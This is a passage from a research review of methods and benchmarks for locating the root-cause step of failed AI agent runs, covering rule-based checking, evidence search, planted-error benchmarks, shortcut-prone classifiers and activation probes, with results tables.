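2. A language model writes rules that should hold throughout the run, using the descriptions of the agent's tools and any written policy.
3. At each step, the model adds rules that depend on the task and on what has happened so far.
4. Each rule has a condition for when it applies, such as a call to a particular tool, and a claim that must then be true. Ordinary code tests claims about structured data, and a language model judges the others.
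5. The tool lists every broken rule with the step and the evidence.
6. A language model acting as judge reads the run and the list, and names the first step whose violations are enough to explain the failure. The judge may overrule a violation that it thinks is mistaken.

In one run, an agent looked up a product and reported that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx generated a rule that this number must match the tool's response, recounted the options, and found that the agent's number was wrong.

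The step that breaks a rule is not always the step where the trouble started. In the invoice run, step 6 would break a rule that the ledger check must come before sending. Identifying step 4 would take a rule that compares the amount the agent read with the net total in the file.

The table shows how often GPT-5 named the labelled step with and without this help. The last column adds the checklist that Barke and colleagues wrote for classifying errors.

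| Source of the runs | Failed runs | Judge alone | With violations | With violations and checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, retail customer service | 39 | 29.9% | 42.7% | 39.3% |
| Flash, cloud incidents | 42 | 80.2% | 81.7% | 80.2% |
| Magentic-One | 44 | 32.6% | 34.1% | 35.6% |
| Mixture of other agents | 45 | 51.9% | 61.5% | 61.5% |

Barke and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 75% over an adapted version of the Who&When procedure. Comparing the same judge with and without the violations is fairer. By that measure, AgentRx helped a good deal on two of the four sources. The gain on Magentic-One was about one run, and there was little to gain on Flash, where the median run has three steps. A cheaper version that writes all its rules at once costs $0.18 per run, compared with $0.05 for the judge alone.

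The violations can also mislead the judge. In a Flash run, a database query failed because the service was unreachable, but most of the broken rules concerned how the agent had called it, which suggested the wrong type of failure. In a Magentic-One run, the orchestrator wrongly assumed that a PDF had been downloaded and planned accordingly. The violations drew attention to a content filter that blocked the run at step 51, long after the mistake.

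### Looking for more evidence

Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, attribute low scores to models settling too early on a plausible diagnosis. Their method, Continual Search, gives the judge tools for reading a run's files, so the whole log doesn't have to fit into one prompt. The judge first answers the benchmark's usual question. The program then prompts it over three more turns to challenge its answer and look for evidence it has not yet examined. In a control condition, the judge starts from the same first answer but is prompted only to reconsider it.

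The table gives results on five benchmarks. Log length is in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Each benchmark has its own scoring method, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Benchmark | Median log | Judge | First answer | After reconsidering | After searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaRCA-Mix | 286,000 | Opus 4.8 | 0.471 | 0.479 | 0.608 |
| | | GPT-5.5 | 0.356 | 0.569 | 0.569 |
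| TRAIL | 100,000 | Opus 4.8 | 0.482 | 0.488 | 0.543 |
| | | GPT-5.5 | 0.429 | 0.459 | 0.494 |
| TELBench | 39,000 | Opus 4.8 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.152 |
| | | GPT-5.5 | 0.182 | 0.212 | 0.242 |
| AgentRx (τ-bench runs) | 7,200 | Opus 4.8 | 0.414 | 0.379 | 0.379 |
| | | GPT-5.5 | 0.310 | 0.345 | 0.241 |
| Who&When (short runs) | 2,400 | Opus 4.8 | 0.373 | 0.349 | 0.349 |
| | | GPT-5.5 | 0.516 | 0.492 | 0.437 |

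Searching helped on the three benchmarks with long logs. On MegaRCA-Mix, the improvement is mostly in recognising the type of fault, because the labels classify the first consequential error by type. TELBench scores the location of the error, but it has only 33 runs, and the gain for Opus 4.8 is two runs. With GPT-5.5 on MegaRCA-Mix, reconsidering worked as well as searching.

On short logs, the extra turns lowered accuracy. GPT-5.5 got ten more of the 126 Who&When runs wrong after searching than before. Raj and colleagues argue that the judge had already read nearly the whole log, so the instruction to challenge its answer only pushed it to change a correct one.

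On TRAIL, a majority vote over four independent answers from Opus 4.8 worked less well than Continual Search. The vote scored 0.430, which was worse than a single answer, and it cost almost twice as much as Continual Search.

In the longest third of the logs in MegaRCA-Mix and TELBench, searching did no better than the first answer, although it should help most there if unread evidence were the main obstacle. The judge may not have searched far enough. On TRAIL, Opus 4.8 had read about 24,000 distinct tokens after four turns, up from 20,000 after the first, while the median log has 100,000.

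### Planted errors

A benchmark can avoid disputes over where an error began by inserting the error at a known step. In *Who&When Pro*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) replay a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, inject an error there, and let the agent continue. This produced 12,326 failed runs based on 26 existing benchmarks. According to the *whowhen pro* dataset card, each label gives the agent, the step and one of 17 kinds of error, such as a numerical error or inadequate verification.

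The method establishes where one error is, but that error may not be the only cause of the failure. Suppose an experimenter replays the invoice run up to step 3 a hundred times and makes the agent read the gross total at step 4. By the invented figures, 40 runs would fail, and in 34 of those the agent would also skip the ledger check at step 5. The benchmark would label step 4 as the root cause in all 40. A model that chose step 5 in one of those 34 runs would be marked wrong, although running the check would probably have saved the run.

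Scores on Who&When Pro are far higher than on Who&When. GPT-5.6 Luna, reading step by step, found 63.6% of the planted errors in text runs, about twice its score on the short Who&When runs. *ReCast* found 91.4% after training on other runs from Who&When Pro. The task is easier partly because the runs average only 7.5 steps, so a random guess is right about a quarter of the time.

A judge may also recognise the planted errors for the wrong reasons. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined whether a judge could find them without comparing different parts of the run. Some errors seem to require such a comparison. In one run of ALFAgent, which plays a text game, the agent declares a book ready to be put away, and only an earlier step shows that it never found the book.

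Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that scores each step using only the words in that step. It found the planted error in all 311 ALFAgent runs and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of another system, smolagents. GPT-4.1, which could read the entire run, found 58.8% of the ALFAgent errors. The classifier relied most on common words such as "already", "so" and "now".

There are two possible explanations. The injection adds an instruction to the agent's prompt, which may leave traces in the wording. Alternatively, the mistakes in the faulty steps may be so obvious that a careful reader can spot them without context. Xu and Gao could not tell which explanation was right. Either way, a high score on these runs is not evidence that a judge can trace an error through a run.

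ALFAgent had a second clue to the planted error's location, which was that the agent's steps after the error contained no written reasoning. Choosing the last step with any reasoning, regardless of its content, found the error in 310 of the 311 runs.

To find out whether models learn this shortcut, Xu and Gao trained two small models on the ALFAgent labels, twice each. All four trained judges scored at least 99.7% on runs they had not seen. Xu and Gao then filled the empty steps after the error with plausible reasoning about the task and left the error where it was. The two smaller judges lost 98 and 99 points, and the two larger ones lost 31 and 36. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were not trained on the labels, lost at most 9. The trained judges' original benchmark scores did not reveal this difference. The experiment covers only one agent system, so it does not show how often training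 causes this problem.

### The mix of failures

AFTraj, another benchmark, combines planted errors with mistakes that agents made on their own. Xu and Gao scored the two kinds separately:

| Method | All 163 errors | 55 natural errors | 108 planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier using Qwen3-8B's activations | 62.0% | 30.9% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.7% | 54.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 54.5% | 48.1% |
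| Classifier reading one step's words | 50.3% | 20.0% | 65.7% |

The word classifier ties with GPT-4.1 overall, but a developer debugging real failures would much prefer GPT-4.1. The classifier that uses activations ranks first only because planted errors make up 66.3% of the benchmark. If their share fell below 63.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro would overtake it.

Some of the difference may come from the tasks. Every coding failure in AFTraj is planted, while most failures in agentic tasks are natural. Among the 68 agentic failures, the word classifier's advantage on planted errors shrinks from 46 points to 12.5, and the remaining advantage could be due to chance.

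The scoring rule can also change a comparison. In Aegis, a third benchmark, the task is to identify the set of faulty agents in a conversation. By its usual measure, which gives partial credit, GPT-4.1 scored 50.0% and blaming every agent scored 49.2%. When only the exact set counted, GPT-4.1 was right 20.7% of the time, compared with 1.5% for blaming every agent.

### Inside the models

Zheng's group looked for information about the root cause in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They recorded the activations at the end of each step in Who&When runs and trained a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of these numbers, to score how likely each step was to be the one labelled as the root cause. They took the highest-scoring step as the probe's answer.

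Zheng and colleagues compared probes with prompting on seven small open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. On the short runs, the probes found the labelled step 37% to 48% of the time, while the best of three prompting methods for each model found it 11% to 24% of the time. On the longer runs, the probes found it 18% to 29% of the time and prompting 4% to 18%. They call the difference between probes and prompting a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

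The researchers then tried to close the gap by changing how the model computes its answer. A language model contains many *attention heads*, components that move information from one part of the text to another. Using labelled runs, they picked up to five heads that tended to focus on the faulty step when the model was about to answer, and up to five that contributed most to the step number the model produced. On a new run, the program chooses a step by taking a vote among the first group, then pushes the second group towards that step's number. This method, which they call *grafting*, beat the best prompting result for all seven models on both parts of the benchmark, scoring 22% to 38% on the short runs and 11% to 29% on the longer ones.

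Saying that a model "knows" the root cause is probably too strong. The probes learned from labelled Who&When runs, whereas the prompted models had no examples. A probe could score higher by learning where labels tend to fall or how the blamed agents write, much as Xu and Gao's classifiers did. Training a word classifier on the same runs would be a good test of this. Grafting is better evidence because it uses heads the model already has, but it also relies on labels to choose them.

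The gap may not exist in larger models either. GPT-5.6 Terra's prompted score of 52.4% on the short runs is higher than any probe's, and Zheng's group had no access to its activations. Any information the activations contain is also hard to see. *ReCast* found that last-layer activations at the root-cause step closely resembled those at other steps of the same run, and separating them required training on labelled failures.

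### Why are the scores so low?

Long logs are part of the explanation. In LongRCA Bench, all six methods were less accurate on every group of longer runs than on the shortest group. But accuracy didn't fall steadily with length, and the new method did better on the longest group (23.6%) than on the second longest (18.6%). The groups also contain different kinds of tasks, so Zhang and colleagues don't claim to have measured the effect of length. Length can't explain errors on the short Who&When runs, because GPT-5.5 got about half of them wrong even though their median log is a few pages.

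Weak causal reasoning is another likely reason, although the evidence is indirect. In LongRCA Bench, better retrieval gave the model the labelled step more often, but the number of correct answers rose by less, so the model could be given the labelled step and still choose another. Choosing a root cause requires predicting how the run would have gone after a correction, and none of these benchmarks tests that prediction separately. An experimenter could ask a model whether correcting a given step would make the run succeed, and then replay the run with that correction to check.

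Models do better when they only have to classify the cause and can investigate it. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, GPT-5.2 Codex classified the faults behind failures on software tasks, using a copy of the environment where it could run code and tests. Its agreement with people had a kappa of 0.833, compared with 0.929 for agreement between people. Weaker models too often attributed the agent's mistakes to the task. Classifying the fault is much less specific than identifying which of 145 steps went wrong, but it may be enough for a developer to decide whether to fix the agent or the test.

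The labels also limit the scores. When two students labelled the same LongRCA run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, so the best method's 24.1% is closer to human performance than it seems. The comparison is rough because the method was scored against the labels after experts had reviewed the disputed ones. If steps up to five apart count as a match, the method scores 37.4% and the students agree 50.3% of the time. Labels can be wrong even when nobody disputes them. Qi and colleagues, for example, had people read suggestions from language models and then judge from the log which correction would have saved the run, but did not require them to test it.

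Ambiguous labels probably account for much of the gap between current scores and 100%, but they don't explain why models do worse than people on the same runs. The length of the runs and the models' weak reasoning are better explanations, though existing results can't separate their effects. A benchmark could separate them by adding harmless steps to short runs and accepting as a root cause every step whose correction made the run succeed in repeated replays.
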